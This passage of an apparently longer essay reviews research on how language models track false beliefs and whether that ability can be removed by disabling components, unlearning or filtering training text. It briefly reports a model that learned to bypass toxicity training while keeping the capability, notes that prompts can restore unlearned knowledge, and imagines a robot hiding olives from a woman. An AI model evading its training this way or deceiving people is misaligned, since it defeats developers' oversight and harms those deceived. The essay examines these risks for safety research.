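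| Source of the signal | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than a signal taken from beliefs. A signal taken from Python lists had three quarters of the effect. When Sahin and colleagues shuffled the same signals among the heads, the effect almost disappeared. The transfer to photographs and code was weaker, so the three tasks probably share a component but not all of them.

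People may differ from the model here. Sahin and colleagues note that a region of the human brain at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Tsvilodub and colleagues took their comparison stories from such research. But if a language model uses the same heads for Tom's keys and for an old bus schedule, comparing the two cancels out heads that contribute much to its answers. This may be one reason why removing the units Tsvilodub and colleagues selected did so little more damage than removing the control units.

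### How a model looks up a belief

Besides detecting that a belief is out of date, the model must find out what the belief is. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in three large models, using simple stories about two people who fill containers. In such a story, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla might fill a cup with coffee, and the model would be asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

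The process works a little like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy of a number on the coat and another in the owner's pocket:

1. While reading the story, the model gives each person, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for "second person" and "second container".
2. When it reaches the question, it brings the labels for Carla and the cup to the end of the text and looks back for the drink stored with matching labels. This gives it the label "second drink".
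3. It uses that label to look back once more and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such step a lookback. To test the last one, they used a second story with the people in the opposite order and different drinks, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied part of the model's internal state from the second story into the first. The model answered "tea" when they copied from a late layer, but when they copied from a middle layer it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The middle layer must have carried the label "first drink", which refers to beer in Bob and Carla's story.

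If the text adds that Carla can see what Bob does, the model creates another label that links the two people and lets it use Bob's actions to answer questions about Carla's beliefs. Its record of her beliefs therefore depends on what she could see, and altering the model's internal state changes its answer. In these simple stories, the models thus meet the two tests that distinguish an implicit attribution of belief from a coincidence.

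The lookback is not specific to reasoning about minds, however. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models use it widely, because a model processes a text before it receives a question and needs to store information where it can find it again. A model would also need the lookback to answer a question about which drawer holds the spoons. Sahin and colleagues think the heads they studied and the lookbacks may belong to one process, in which the heads signal whether to use the old state or the current one and a lookback then retrieves it.

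### Signs that the parts can come apart

Two other studies from 2026 make removal look more feasible. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the models store the colours in a form that does not distinguish belief from reality. A separate component, active when the model reaches the question, determines whether it answers with the colour Anna believes the cup to be or the true one.

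Removing the component for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and the model tended to give the true colour instead. Removing the component for reality, or a random one of the same size, had almost no effect on accuracy on those questions. This result is close to what a designer would want, a model that can still give the colour of the cup but not the colour Anna thinks it is.

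Removing mental-state reasoning might also damage other abilities. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models use the same arrangement for other situations that differ from present reality, such as counterfactual, fictional and past ones. A model that could not distinguish Anna's view from the facts might also lose track of what is true only in a novel, or of what would have happened if the jar had been open. Much of human culture consists of stories, history and plans. The removal test covered only short sentences about belief and reality, so it is unknown whether the damage would spread that far.

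Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process the information at each position after attention has gathered it. On average, tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons, while tasks from different areas shared only 3.0%.

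The researchers then disrupted the neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. Disrupting the neurons for a social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks from other areas. For formal reasoning, disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0%. Social reasoning is therefore partly separate from other abilities, but a 7.9% loss is far from eliminating it.

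This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings about photographs and code. Han and colleagues studied neurons, while Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads. Only two of the nine social tasks were about beliefs and goals. The others were about relationships, norms and emotions, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. A model could have a fairly separate store of knowledge about people and still use general machinery to track who has seen what. Without that store, it might judge feelings poorly but still work out where Jill will look for her toy.

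### Filtering and unlearning

Disabling parts of a model is mainly a research method. Developers who want to remove something from a finished model more often use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular content and leave the rest unchanged. Research on unlearning has had other targets, and any attempts to unlearn mental-state reasoning, or to filter it out of the training text, are not well known.

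*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares dangerous knowledge with toxic language and argues that removing them requires different methods, because models represent them differently. It also describes earlier work in which a model trained to avoid toxic language learned to bypass the underlying capability, which stayed largely in place. A model trained to stop talking about beliefs might likewise keep tracking them.

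Safety training unintentionally makes models less willing to attribute minds to themselves and other non-human things, but leaves their theory of mind almost intact. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found this in three small models. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, undoing the effects of safety training lowered scores on one theory-of-mind test by 1.4 percentage points and raised them on another by 0.2. Neither change was statistically significant.

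Filtering the training text would prevent the ability from forming if designers knew what to filter. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests an experiment to find out which kinds of text improve theory of mind. Leaving out stories about mistaken people might achieve little. If a model uses the same heads for false beliefs and copied lists, it may be able to develop those heads from programming manuals. Sahin and colleagues don't know when in training the heads appear. A stricter filter that removed every passage about what people want or think would also remove most novels, letters and conversations.

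Even complete removal might not last. *UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that a user can put unlearned knowledge back into a model by including it in a prompt. Suppose the knowledge that people act on their beliefs had been removed from a model. If a user wrote that people look for things where they last saw them, a model that can follow rules and keep track of events could then predict where Jill will look. To prevent this, designers would have to monitor the model's prompts as well as what it learned.

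### The dilemma

If a model tracks beliefs with the same machinery that it uses for photographs, lists and fiction, removing that machinery will also damage skills that designers wanted to keep. Machinery this general may not count as attributing mental states at all, in which case it would be unclear what a ban on modelling minds prohibits.

The evidence for the first half is good but incomplete. Sahin and colleagues showed that belief questions share important heads with other questions, but they swapped and adjusted the heads' outputs rather than disabling the heads to see which skills failed. Interventions that disabled parts of a model either caused widespread damage or, as with Anna's cup, were tested on only a narrow range of skills. A more careful method might find a component that links general machinery to particular people, and remove only that component.

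A model can attribute a belief using only general mechanisms, even if the same mechanisms also handle photographs, which have no beliefs. A person who used only ordinary memory and logic to work out that Jill will look in the drawer would still have attributed a belief to her. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether their models reason about minds at all, and because their stories follow a few fixed templates, a fairly abstract template might be enough to answer the questions. Still, in the stories about Bob and Carla, the model keeps a record for a particular person, updates it according to what that person could see, and uses it to answer questions about what that person believes. This is a limited form of level 3 attribution. It would be richer if the same record also led the model to expect Carla to be surprised when she tasted beer.

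For safety, what a robot can do with an ability matters more than whether the ability is called mental-state reasoning. A robot that can predict where the woman will look for her olives can hide them from her, whether it uses machinery specialized for minds or the general machinery that handles old bus schedules. A rule that exempted general machinery because it isn't about minds would therefore allow the ability that worried the advocates of exclusion.

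All of these experiments tested models that had finished learning from text, and none tested whether a model could still learn from people after the intervention. A model that could no longer track people's beliefs might still be able to open a jar using what it learned in training. It might fail only when someone had swapped two jars and a woman who didn't know about the swap told it which one to open.
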